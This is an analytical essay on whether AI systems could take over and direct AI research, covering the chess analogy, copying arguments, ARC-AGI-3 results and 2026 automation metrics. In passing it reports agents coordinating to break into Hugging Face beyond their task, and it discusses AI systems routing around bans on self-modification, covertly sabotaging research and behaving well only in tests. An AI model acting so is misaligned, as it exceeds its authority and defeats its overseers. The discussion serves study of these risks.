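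It is unclear when people stopped improving the play of chess programs. The programs kept getting stronger, and the best are now hundreds of rating points above any human player. A player rated 700 points below an opponent can expect to score less than 2%. In correspondence chess, which allows computers and gives players days for each move, nearly all games between the best players now end in draws, so a person might still add a little without affecting the results. By the late 2010s, though, there was no longer good evidence that a person improved a top program's play at ordinary speeds.

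A strong player can make a team play worse than its program would alone. Suppose the program makes one mistake in 100 moves. Its human partner overrules it on four of those moves, correcting the mistake but replacing three good moves with bad ones. The team now makes three mistakes instead of one. The partner needs to be right in most disagreements to be useful, and a better program makes fewer mistakes for the partner to correct.

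Chess is an imperfect guide to research. Its rules and aim never change, whereas researchers have to decide which problem is worth solving and what would count as a solution. A chess program has complete information about the position, but an AI assistant may not have been told that a colleague tried the same experiment last year or that an instrument has been giving odd readings. A person who supplies such information can help even a much more intelligent partner. A chess program can also practise against itself and get the result within minutes, while the value of a research idea may take years to become clear.

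Some research is more like chess in that it has a fixed aim and a computer can test each attempt immediately. One example is making software run faster without changing its output. AI systems should overtake human-AI teams first in such work. They may do so faster than in chess, where people could still improve on a machine's play for well over a decade after a machine beat the world champion. That interval was close to the 15 years Licklider tentatively estimated for his human-computer partnership, but there is no reason to expect the same interval in research.

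### An alternative to AI or a faster route to it

People who worry about machines surpassing humans sometimes hope that amplifying human intelligence could replace AI, with better tools letting humanity keep advancing while humans stay in charge. The idea is coherent for implants and ordinary software, which a government could in principle allow while restricting AI. But implants don't yet make healthy people think better, and the tools that help researchers most in 2026 are AI systems.

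AI assistants help most in programming, which is a large part of building AI. Engelbart chose programmers as his first users so that the gains would feed back into his research, and AI companies now get the same benefit from selling and using coding assistants. Using AI to make AI researchers more capable is therefore already an early form of recursive self-improvement.

AI assistants may be a weak way to raise human intelligence while people remain essential to research. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if AI can do only some parts of research, a shortage of human labour could hold back the rest, and each extra unit of computing power spent on AI assistants would then add less. A researcher who has time to read the work of five assistants would get limited use from a hundred. This gives companies a strong reason to automate the reading and judging as well, and the assistants would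 then replace researchers instead of amplifying them.

Amplification could still change which kinds of progress come first. The same assistant can help one researcher make models more powerful and another test whether they are safe, so the effect depends partly on who gets access and computing time. Companies and governments decide this, and competition pushes them to favour capability research.

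Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be clearly safer, but concluded only that it might give people more options. He feared that it would create a "rather sinister elite" of enhanced humans who kept their evolved taste for deadly competition, and thought a mind built from scratch might be more benign. With AI assistants, the elite would probably be whoever controlled the best models and the most computing power. They would need no implants, and their advantage would grow with each model they built.

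## What it means for a machine to match human intelligence

At some level of ability, an AI system can replace researchers instead of making them more productive. The second claim is that this level is human intelligence. But people use "human-level" to describe very different levels of ability, and the claim is plainly false for some of them.

### Which humans, and at what price

A machine that matched a typical adult could follow instructions and learn an office job, but it couldn't do AI research, because a typical adult can't.

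A machine that matched the best expert in every field would be more capable than any person who has ever lived. It could check a proof like a leading mathematician, lay out a chip like a leading engineer, and notice when one problem was relevant to the other. Human-level AI, as usually defined, is less capable than this.

A research organisation can do things that none of its members could do alone, because they specialise, correct one another and remember which experiments failed. The second claim is about replacing such an organisation, although it is usually stated as if one mind were replacing another.

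Cost and speed matter as well as quality. Suppose two systems write code for training a model as well as a human programmer does, but one takes an hour and costs $10 while the other takes a month and costs $1 million. No company would use the second. Cunningham and colleagues therefore call AI research automatable when AI can, on its own, make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers at the same cost. Even then, regulation or slow adoption might keep people doing the research.

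### One mind, a million copies and a faster mind

Billions of people already have human-level intelligence, and very few of them have contributed to AI. Even a machine as good as one of the better researchers at an AI laboratory would add little if it thought at human speed. It wouldn't sleep, so it could work 8,760 hours a year instead of about 2,000, and do the work of a little over four people. In a laboratory with 2,000 researchers, that would add about 0.2% to the research labour. The machine couldn't replace the laboratory, and it would hardly change the pace of AI progress.

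The usual reply is that the machine would be software. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion*, list several advantages that this would give it:

- **Copying.** Raising and training a human researcher takes decades. Copying a program takes minutes or hours, and its owner can keep making copies until they fill the available computers.
- **Speed.** Signals travel along human nerve fibres at about 75 metres per second at most. Electronic signals travel more than a million times as fast, and a program can move to faster hardware when somebody builds it.
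- **Editing.** An engineer can change one part of a digital mind, test the result and undo it if it fails. Nobody can do that to a colleague's brain.

Sotala, in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, adds that digital minds could transfer skills to one another and might co-operate perfectly. Copying is the most certain of these advantages, because companies already run many copies of each model. Editing is less certain, because the individual roles of the billions of numbers in a modern language model are mostly unknown. Developers therefore usually change a model by training it further, which can have side effects.

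Suppose the laboratory runs a million copies of the machine. If the original only matched a typical adult, the laboratory would gain a million office workers but no researchers. If it matched a good researcher, the copies would do the work of about 4.4 million people, because they would not sleep. That is about 2,200 times the laboratory's present research labour. By the growth equation, progress would be about 2,200 times as fast if researchers worked perfectly in parallel (*λ* = 1), or about 100 times as fast if *λ* were 0.6.

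Even the lower figure is probably too high if the laboratory gets no more computers for experiments. If 100,000 chips are set aside for experiments, 2,000 human researchers would have 50 each, while a million copies would have a tenth of a chip each. The copies would also share the original's blind spots, so if it wrongly dismissed an idea, they all would, whereas someone in a human laboratory might disagree. Training the copies differently from one another would reduce this problem.

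A million copies could therefore replace the laboratory's researchers, but to replace the whole laboratory they would also have to organise their own work. There is some evidence that AI systems can do this without a human manager. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 AI agents (systems that act on their own over many steps) cybersecurity tests to complete separately. The agents instead coordinated through a makeshift message board and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although their task did not include this. Still, attacking one company is much simpler than running a research programme for years.

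The last case is an emulated researcher, a detailed software copy of a particular person's brain that runs 100 times as fast as the original. Nobody can make one yet. In a calendar year she would do about 100 years of thinking, as much as about 100 colleagues would do, and the laboratory employs far more people than that. But 100 colleagues can't divide up a proof in which every step depends on the one before. If the proof would take one of them a year, she would finish it in under four days.

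A researcher who thought 100 times faster than her colleagues could not make the computers run any faster. A three-month training run would feel to her like 25 years. Her colleagues would find her astonishingly quick, while she would find the laboratory almost at a standstill. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) distinguishes an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence, and compares what the fast minds would experience with what ordinary people would see from outside.

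She could replace a small group of theorists but not a laboratory that depends on large experiments. A thousand copies of her would come much closer. But if the copies did take over, whether humans were still needed would be debatable, since each copy would have a human's memories, aims and ways of thinking.

### How many researchers one company could run

Chan and colleagues estimate that one company could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. They base this on a short calculation about tokens, the fragments of text that a language model produces one at a time.

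OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives:

10¹³ / (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷, or 20 million researchers

They allow for an error of about ten times in either direction, so their range is 2 million to 200 million.

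If a copy wrote 100 tokens a second, it would finish one person's daily work in about 83 minutes. Running day and night, it would do the work of 17 people, so about 1.2 million copies could do the work of 20 million people.

The calculation assumes that an expert-level AI researcher would cost no more to run than today's systems. It also assumes that all the computing power goes to research and none to paying customers. The token count comes from systems below expert level, and a better researcher might have to think for much longer. The table shows how the estimate changes if all of these assumptions are badly wrong.

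| Assumption | Equivalent researchers |
|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues' central estimate | 20 million |
| Research gets only a tenth of the computing power | 2 million |
| A day's work also takes 100 times as many tokens | 20,000 |
| Each token also costs ten times as much to produce | 2,000 |

Even if the estimate were 10,000 times too high, the company could still run as many researchers as the imaginary laboratory employs. So the estimate doesn't need to be accurate to support the view that copying would matter enormously.

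It is much less clear what so many researchers would achieve. Some problems have to be solved in sequence, no matter how many people work on them. Chan and colleagues also point out that the economic models of research have been checked mainly against growth of a few percent a year. Nobody has observed a field in which the number of researchers rose from thousands to millions almost overnight. The calculation also assumes that the hardest step, building the first expert-level AI researcher, has already been done.

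### Why there may be no moment of parity

All three thought experiments start from a machine that is about as good as a person at everything relevant. Current systems have more uneven abilities. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, which OpenAI published in July 2026, credits the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics. The same model had scored only 7.8% on a set of puzzle games that members of the public can solve.

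The games are part of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, whose co-founder François Chollet argued against the intelligence explosion in 2017. The games come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did far better, scoring 62.7% in one test set-up and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

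OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the launch that people might later date the creation of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level AI) to around that time, and perhaps to the new model. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that many researchers objected to the higher score because it relied on software specific to OpenAI.

That software is called a harness. It passes the state of the game to the model and controls what the model can remember. ARC Prize's standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The news site TNW originally compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. It later corrected this in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. On the standard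 harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%.

The harness matters less for the comparison with people. A human player remembers what she was thinking one move ago, so a harness that lets a model do the same seems fair. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet took a similar view in an earlier dispute over GPT-5.6 Sol. He accepted general-purpose settings open to all of a company's customers and rejected only harnesses built for the benchmark. The 99.9% is probably the better figure for comparing Astra with people, although the standard harness is better for comparing models with one another.

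This result depends on which people Astra was compared with and what they were doing. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and took the median number of moves among those who completed each level. With the more generous harness, Astra needed fewer moves than this median on 96% of the levels, so it surpassed a typical person at learning small games. But its best run cost nearly $19,000, enough to pay people to play more than 1,000 games at the rates in ARC Prize's study.

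ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI. It defines AGI as a system that could acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently, whereas these games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, also thought the model was an advance but not proof of AGI. He expected it to do best on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and to have a lot of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world.

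Other results support the critics. Live Science reports that Astra scored no higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on an independent index of general ability and fell in the rankings on a test of workplace tasks from 44 occupations. According to Chan and colleagues, Astra also fails some of OpenAI's own debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Brockman's claim therefore seems premature, but the critics can't point to a stable list of things machines can't do. Once the best models have learned how one of ARC Prize's games works, they usually play it about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing more moves than people even after learning to solve the games.

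Even the ranking of AI systems against one another depends on the test. In November 2026, Anthropic's newer model Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Later that month, it ranked eighth overall in a list based on users' votes, but first for building web pages, according to *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on the Chinese technology site IT之家. If AI systems cannot be ranked on a single scale, there will be no single measure of when they surpass people.

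A system will match human intelligence in general, if it ever does, when its weakest important ability reaches the human level, and by then its strongest abilities will be far above that level. Computers passed people at arithmetic in the 1940s and at chess in 1997, and a system that finally learned to debug research code as well as an expert would not get worse at mathematics. This unevenness supports the second claim, because the first system to match its developers at everything would be much better than they are at some things. It also means that a few persistent weaknesses in an otherwise superhuman system could keep people necessary for a long time.

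### Whether general parity is the right threshold

Many of a system's weaknesses don't stop it from building AI. A system that can't comfort a patient or judge a perfume may still be able to design a better training method. Cunningham and colleagues therefore divide capabilities into narrow ones, which help to improve algorithms, and broad ones, which produce value in the rest of the economy. Better algorithms may improve the broad capabilities too, but these are not part of the self-improvement loop because, in the model, they don't help to improve the algorithms.

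Broad capabilities may not accelerate even when algorithmic efficiency does, if they respond less and less to better algorithms, for example because they depend on data that AI systems can't generate. Suppose the exponent *p* in the growth equation is 1.2, and each 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency weakens the response of broad capabilities by 0.3%. Broad capabilities accelerate only if *p* − 0.3 is above 1, and here it is 0.9. Each doubling of efficiency would make efficiency grow about 15% faster and broad capabilities about 7% more slowly. A laboratory could be in the middle of an intelligence explosion while its products improved more and more slowly in law or medicine.

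Cunningham and colleagues call the clean division a strong simplification. An acceleration of this kind would probably also reach mathematics and most programming, where answers are easy to check, and might eventually spread to other work. AI research also involves several skills. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with making an existing model run efficiently, which can be tested quickly, than with choosing a new architecture (the basic design of a model), which is expensive to evaluate. A system could therefore be excellent at improving efficiency and still need people to choose architectures.

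AI research will probably be among the first occupations that AI systems can take over. Chan and colleagues note that most of it happens on computers and that much of it has clear measures of success. AI companies also understand their own work better than they understand other occupations, and automating it could give them a large advantage over competitors. If so, AI will reach expert level at AI research before it reaches human level overall, and a system could take over its own technical development while remaining worse than most people at many ordinary jobs.

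The reverse is also possible. A system might match capable people in every field but cost $5 million a year to run, several times the salary of the researcher it could replace. Its developers would have human-level AI but little reason to use it for research until it became cheaper. For the second claim, a better threshold than general parity is whether a group of AI systems, at a price their developers can pay, could do everything a research organisation does to improve AI. That includes deciding what to work on, which researcher counts and benchmark scores don't measure directly.

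## The argument that a human-level system could direct its own development

The claim that people would no longer have to manage the development of human-level AI rests on a short argument:

1. Developing AI, which includes managing its development, is intellectual work that humans do.
2. A human-level system can do any intellectual work that humans do.
3. So a human-level system could develop AI without humans.

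This is a parity argument, because the machine only has to equal its developers, whereas Good's ultraintelligent machine had to surpass them. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding describes a popular version that starts with a machine able to do any cognitive task at least as well as any human. By definition, such a machine could do AI research, though one that only matched capable people might not be able to.

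The argument doesn't depend on how fast AI improves. Thorstad disputes the hypothesis that the general intelligence of artificial agents will grow faster and faster and cause a break in human history. Even if he is right that no such acceleration is coming, a system might still direct its own development as fast as people would have, or more slowly.

### How Chalmers's argument differs

Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that person as the person is beyond a mouse. He argues that AI will arrive within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+. He qualifies each claim with "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear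 war or a decision not to create them.

The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction isn't extendible, because parents can't easily change it to have more intelligent children. Copying a brain into software isn't either, because a more accurate copy wouldn't be more intelligent than the original. Machine learning probably is, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training.

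This step of Chalmers's argument doesn't depend on who extends the method. He writes that "we" will be able to do it, and the AI itself need not do any of the research during those decades. If the step did require the AI to extend the method, his argument would have a serious problem, because a system no cleverer than an average adult couldn't do AI research.

AI systems have to design their own successors only in the step from AI+ to AI++. This step depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose people score 100 on some scale of intelligence and can build a system that scores 110. If the thesis is true, that system is also 10% better at design, so it can build one that scores 121, which can build one that scores 133. The 49th system is more than 100 times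 as intelligent as people. But if each generation's gain is only half the previous one (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), the scores level off at about 121.

Chalmers supports the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He says a fairly small advantage in design ability allowed Turing to design a computer, while the average person designs nothing important. This is weak evidence, since many other mathematicians and engineers contributed to the first computers.

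In a later reply to his critics, Chalmers repeats a parody that a teacher in one of his audiences suggested. A "superteacher" better than every existing teacher could train even better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects one, probably because pupils' brains limit what any teacher can achieve. The comparison isn't exact, because AI designers can change the learner itself, but being good at producing one's own successors is clearly not enough for an explosion. Chalmers thinks the success of his argument may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper focused on it. The estimates of the returns to research address a similar question but don't settle it either.

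Either Chalmers's argument or the parity argument can therefore fail while the other holds. If the proportionality thesis is false, a human-level system might still run its own development, with smaller and smaller gains. If human-level systems are poor research managers, people could still build AI+ themselves, and those systems could then direct further development. Chalmers also notes that the process could in principle start with a system far below human level overall, if it were good enough at designing better systems. One example would be a system that does AI research at an expert level.

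### What managing development requires

In the parity argument, management counts as intellectual work, but this is only partly true. The managers of an AI laboratory have at least six jobs, and most of them require more than intelligence.

| Job | What intelligence can do | What else the job takes |
|---|---|---|
| Setting goals | Work out which goals are achievable and what they would cost | Aims to start from, and authority to commit the laboratory to them |
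| Choosing research directions | Predict which ideas are likely to work | Nothing |
| Allocating computing power | Work out which experiments deserve it | Control of the computers |
| Judging results | Design tests and interpret them | Usually nothing, but contact with users if the question is whether a model helps them |
| Deciding on release | Estimate the benefits and risks | Legal authority, and someone who answers for any harm |
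| Securing money and hardware | Plan purchases and persuade investors | Property, the legal power to sign contracts, and the physical means to build and install equipment |

A system that only matched the intelligence of a laboratory's research director could do all the director's thinking, but it couldn't move chips from one project to another unless someone gave it the director's job. An equally able person from outside the laboratory would be in the same position. *On the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (2017), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, makes the related point that some individuals have profoundly influenced humanity, but typically not through intelligence alone.

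Authority is fairly easy to pass on, however. The owners could give a system a budget, the passwords to the computers and permission to start and stop projects. If progress then continued without human managers, people would no longer be needed as directors, even though the owners could take the authority back. Ownership need not be an obstacle either, since a company can own a data centre and let a system decide what runs there. Physical work is harder to hand over, because someone or something has to build the factories and install the chips. If people did this on the system's instructions, they would still be needed, but only as labour.

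It is less clear that a system could set its own goals. A clever system might work out that halving the cost of training would help the company most, but it couldn't work out from intelligence alone whether the company should exist to cure diseases, make money or win wars. The law professor Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, restates the standard view that any set of goals is compatible with any level of ability. A system would have to get its basic aims from its owners' instructions or from its training. Human directors also get their aims from something other than intelligence, so this limit isn't specific to machines. But a system could make every decision in a laboratory and still be carrying out purposes that people had chosen.

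Chalmers treats shortages of resources as one kind of defeater. Most feedback loops in nature run out of some resource, such as energy, and a lack of money could stop this one too. He expects the available energy to last for many generations of AI+, which might also find new sources. He also admits that the line between lacking an ability and lacking the circumstances to use it is blurred. Most people would say that a brilliant researcher without a computer has the ability to do AI research but can't use it at the moment. In that sense, a human-level system "could" direct its own development even if it had no chips, money or permission. To show that humans would no longer be needed, one would also have to show that the system could get all three without them.

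### Brains, communities and unwritten skills

People have human-level intelligence, but they can't redesign their own brains. Chollet uses a broader version of this point to support his claim that no mind can build a greater one. In a passage that Mind Matters (2018) quotes, he argued that billions of human brains have existed and none has built a greater mind on its own.

Nearly all of those people lived before computers and never tried, so their lives don't count as billions of failed attempts. AI developers also choose a type of network, a collection of data and a training method rather than redesigning a brain, and the training produces abilities that nobody wrote into the program. A human-level system could train a successor in the same way, without understanding the billions of numbers inside itself. Chalmers gave a similar answer to the AI researcher Igor Aleksander, who had argued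 that designing a system more intelligent than humans requires complete self-knowledge.

The first step would therefore probably be one system building another, which makes "self-improvement" a slightly misleading name. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, part of the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that AI systems might eventually change themselves more freely, either by becoming able to understand and edit their own internal numbers or by inventing a more comprehensible kind of AI. The parity argument doesn't require an AI to do either of these things, since human developers can't do them.

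*Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) uses a mathematical model of a reasoning agent to argue that there are important limits on how much such an agent can improve its predictions of its environment by modifying itself. For example, an agent can't determine from ten tosses whether a coin is very slightly biased, however well it reasons. Limits of this kind count against a sudden leap to superintelligence, but not against an AI matching human developers, because humans are subject to them too.

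A more damaging objection is that AI is the work of large communities. Human masons built Chartres Cathedral, but a robot with the strength and skill of one mason couldn't build it alone. The parity argument similarly makes the mistake of inferring what one human-level system can do from what humans do together. The obvious repair is to replace the single system with a large group, since software is easy to copy. The group would also need the culture that human researchers share. Some critics stress the importance of culture and the body, and Chalmers replies that developers can provide both, for example by giving an AI system a robotic body and surrounding it with other intelligent systems.

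This repair works for a single laboratory's staff but not for everyone the laboratory relies on. Its models use methods that other laboratories published and run on chips that other companies designed and made. If the laboratory replaced its own researchers with AI systems, it would still get these methods and chips from people elsewhere. If every organisation did the same, the AI systems would have to supply one another. In Burtsev's model, some laboratories can keep the process going only by exchanging improvements with others, so a fully automated laboratory's progress might fade if it lost contact with the rest of its field.

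Experts also have skills they can't put into words, which the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge. In a 1974 study of scientists trying to build a new type of laser, the sociologist Harry Collins found that nobody had succeeded using written information alone. They needed contact with people who had already built one. An AI researcher may similarly sense from the shape of a graph that a training run is about to fail, or that a surprisingly good result comes from a bug. A system that had learned only from published papers might lack this sense.

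New employees also lack tacit knowledge, and they acquire it by working alongside others. An AI system could learn from practice too, and AI research leaves an unusually full record in code, logs and messages. But that record may not show, for example, why a senior researcher dropped a promising project after a conversation over lunch. A lack of tacit knowledge is therefore more likely to delay an AI system's takeover of research than to prevent it.

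A system without these skills isn't human-level, so the objection doesn't refute the argument. But defining "human-level" to include every skill that AI research requires makes the argument less useful, because nobody can then infer from high scores on tests of mathematics and coding that a human-level system exists.

### Checking a more capable successor

A system might be unable to tell whether a successor it built was more capable, though it could test many abilities. Deep Blue's programmers couldn't play chess at its level, but they could count its wins. Similarly, a system could check a successor's proofs line by line or time its programs, even if it couldn't have written them.

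Checking is much harder when no quick test exists, as with a ten-year research plan. A judge who can't tell a brilliant plan from a merely persuasive one may reward persuasiveness. Successors would then improve mainly in ways their predecessors could measure.

A successor's goals are also hard to check, because it might behave well in tests and differently afterwards. In a shorter version of his paper, Salib considers whether a system could stop improving itself just before its goals began to drift. He doubts it could, unless it had first solved interpretability, which means working out what a network is doing from its internal numbers. If it stopped too late, the changed system would protect its new goals rather than restore the old ones.

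Small risks could also add up over many generations. If each system had a 95% chance of passing its goals on intact, the chance of 20 generations in a row doing so would be about 36%.

Human developers also face the verification problem, and they build new models without having solved it. So the problem doesn't show that a human-level system would be worse than people at developing AI. It threatens the safety of the result, whoever does the work, and might also give the system a reason not to develop new models.

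### Whether a system would choose to improve itself

The computer scientist Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all advanced AI systems would be driven to improve themselves, because an improvement benefits a system for the rest of its existence. For example, a chess robot that found a way to search twice as many moves per second would play better in every future game. The same reasoning applies to nearly any other goal.

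Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, added that rules against self-improvement probably wouldn't prevent it. A system that had reason to change itself would treat any barrier as a problem to solve. If its designers gave it an aversion to altering its own code, it might build another program to do the forbidden computations. He called self-improvement "in some sense a force of nature" and noted that the human self-improvement industry was worth $8 billion at the time, though the industry's size is weak evidence about machines.

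Omohundro's reasoning also gives a system reason to be cautious about modifying itself. A change that slightly altered its goals would make it act badly, by its present standards, for the rest of its existence. For example, a system that valued books would have strong reason to avoid a modification that made it burn them. Omohundro therefore expected systems to study themselves closely and make their goals explicit before changing anything. He thought they would succeed in this and then go on to modify themselves.

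Chalmers is less sure. He distinguishes situational defeaters, such as disasters and shortages, from motivational ones, in which people or machines choose not to go ahead or prevent others from doing so. He thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely reason an intelligence explosion wouldn't happen. Developers might design AI+ systems with no interest in creating successors, or the systems might be clever enough to see that successors weren't in their interests.

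Salib develops this last possibility into a full argument. He uses words such as "want" and "fear" as shorthand for how a system would act, without assuming that it has feelings. His main example is a system whose training rewarded it for making paper clips. It earned those rewards by bending metal, so it learned to pursue bending metal rather than making paper clips.

Suppose this system trains a more capable successor with exactly the same reward. The successor finds that casting paper clips is faster than bending them, so it learns to pursue casting. It earns more reward than the first system, but it uses up metal that the first system would have bent. Given the first system's goal of bending metal into paper clips, building the successor was a serious mistake.

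Researchers have seen simple programs learn the wrong goal in this way. Salib describes one that learned to open locked chests in a virtual world where keys were scarce. In a world with twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. It had learned to pursue keys at least as strongly as chests.

Exact copies of a system could compete with it even though they would share its goals, which a newly trained successor might not. If the system's goal is to bend as much metal as possible itself, every copy is a competitor for metal. Salib thinks goals of this kind are likely, because training usually rewards a system only for what it does itself.

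Salib thinks that whether a system would refuse to improve itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger of doing so, and aligning a successor (making sure that the successor shares its goals). A system has reason to refuse only while it has the first two abilities and lacks the third. Salib expects alignment to come last, because most people can understand why a more capable machine with different goals would be dangerous, few can improve AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will stall for a time when AI reaches roughly human level, at least if the AI systems have any influence over it.

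This argument is a useful correction to Omohundro's confidence, but it has several weaknesses. Some improvements pose little threat to a system's goals. For example, a program that runs the same model with half the computation does not change the model's internal numbers. Salib accepts that faster hardware would be fairly low-risk, though he thinks a much faster system might develop different priorities. He adds that getting the hardware could require large projects that people would probably notice, such as building a chip factory. A system could make its software more efficient without building a factory.

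Salib's argument also applies only to systems with lasting goals of their own. A system whose only goal was to finish its current task would have no reason to object to its successor's goals, and it would train the successor if that was the task.

The system's developers would also influence whether it improves itself. *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively*, a LessWrong discussion, includes the reply that if AI systems become able to improve themselves, their makers will have them do it. Ord notes that leading AI companies increasingly talk about having an AI system do more and more of the work of building its successor. If a system openly refused, the company would probably retrain it or use another one.

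A hidden refusal would be harder to deal with. Salib suggests that a few capable systems might co-operate to slow AI research by corrupting data, adding bugs to code and producing misleading results. They might trust one another more easily than rival companies do, because they could inspect each other's code or might be identical copies. But such a coalition would have to include every system able to do the research. Chalmers considers a single AI+ that greatly values creating more capable successors. He thinks an intelligence explosion might be inevitable if that system came first, but if it came later, other AI+ systems might be able to stop it.

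If AI systems did refuse, progress would depend on people persuading, retraining or replacing them. Humans would still be needed to direct development, even though the machines had all the necessary abilities.

### A valid version of the argument

The parity argument needs two repairs. It has to be about a group of systems instead of one, and it has to include what managers contribute besides intelligence. With both repairs, it looks like this:

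1. A laboratory's staff develop AI by using their abilities, together with the authority, property and physical means that their jobs give them.
2. A group of AI systems could match the relevant abilities of the whole staff, at a price the owners can pay.
3. The owners could give the group the same authority and the use of the same property and physical means.
4. So the group could develop AI without the staff.

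This version is valid, but its conclusion is narrower than the original's. It covers one laboratory's staff, not its owners or the outside companies that supply its chips. It is also only a conclusion about what the systems could do. Concluding that they would do the work requires assuming that the owners hand over control and that the systems use it as intended.

The argument depends mostly on the premise that the system would be good at choosing research directions and judging results, because its owners can't give it that ability just by deciding to. They can quickly give it a budget and passwords, and competition may give them a reason to do so.

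## How much of AI development AI systems carry out and direct today

AI systems now write most of the code at leading AI companies. This shows that they can already do much of the labour of AI research, but there is much less evidence that they can direct it.

OpenAI's report on its own research, *Research acceleration* (2026), uses Epoch AI's division of AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them. Deciding what to work on is nearly all direction, while building code and datasets and running training and tests are mostly labour. The other phases mix the two. A researcher who analyses an experiment might plot a graph, which is labour, and conclude from it that the whole approach will not work, which is direction.

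### What the companies measure

The best-known measure is the share of code that AI writes. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its working software in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic counts only lines it can trace to Claude. Ordinary software generated some of the rest, so people typed less than 20%.

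Another of the company's figures suggests that engineers typed much less than a fifth of the code. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If engineers had typed a fifth of it, each would have been writing 1.6 times as much by hand as in 2024, which seems unlikely because they now mostly direct and review Claude's work.

Anthropic says, however, that the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues from the same figure that coding agents have still more than doubled the effective output of a researcher at Anthropic. He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. If Claude needs 200 lines for what an engineer did in 100, the increase in work done is only fourfold. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

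Anthropic's R&D Automation Index comes closer to measuring who is in charge. It rates research and engineering tasks on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where humans play no part. The August 2026 figures below come from Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* and Raj's *AI is now building AI*.

| Level | What it means | Share of work |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 to AL2 | From no AI to limited help | Under 10% |
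| AL3, "collaborates" | AI does large parts of a task under close human direction | About two-thirds |
| AL4, "leads" | AI does most of a task from a high-level request, while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5 | AI finds the problem, solves it and puts the solution into use without people | None |

The share at AL4 was less than 1% in February, or about 1% in March according to Chan and colleagues. The share rose very fast, even if the exact starting point is uncertain.

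The index is a prototype with several weaknesses. Anthropic bases it on Slack messages and other internal documents, and uses its own models to do the rating. A model might rate work as finished because a summary of it sounds confident. It would also miss any direction people gave in person and never wrote down.

The share of work that Claude leads can also rise without people giving up any of theirs. If engineers directed 74 tasks as closely as ever and Claude fixed 26 old bugs that nobody had time for, Claude would lead 26% of the work. Some of Claude's work is of this kind. In April 2026, it made more than 800 fixes for one class of errors, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. In an earlier Anthropic survey, staff said they wouldn't otherwise have done 27% of the work they did with Claude.

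More importantly for the second claim, work at the "leads" level still starts with a request from a person, so the index could reach 100% at AL4 even if people chose every goal.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI set this goal itself and judged whether it had met it. The company says people still set research priorities, decide which ideas and results to pursue, and choose whether to scale up or release a system.

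Coding agents at OpenAI still need a lot of human help. OpenAI used an AI classifier to review researchers' sessions with the agents and estimate how long each task would have taken a person. More than half of the successful tasks in the 4-to-8-hour range involved at least one human intervention. Harder tasks needed more steering, so tasks of a few days presumably need more still. The figure counts both rescuing a failing project and answering a trivial question as interventions, and OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was unclear.

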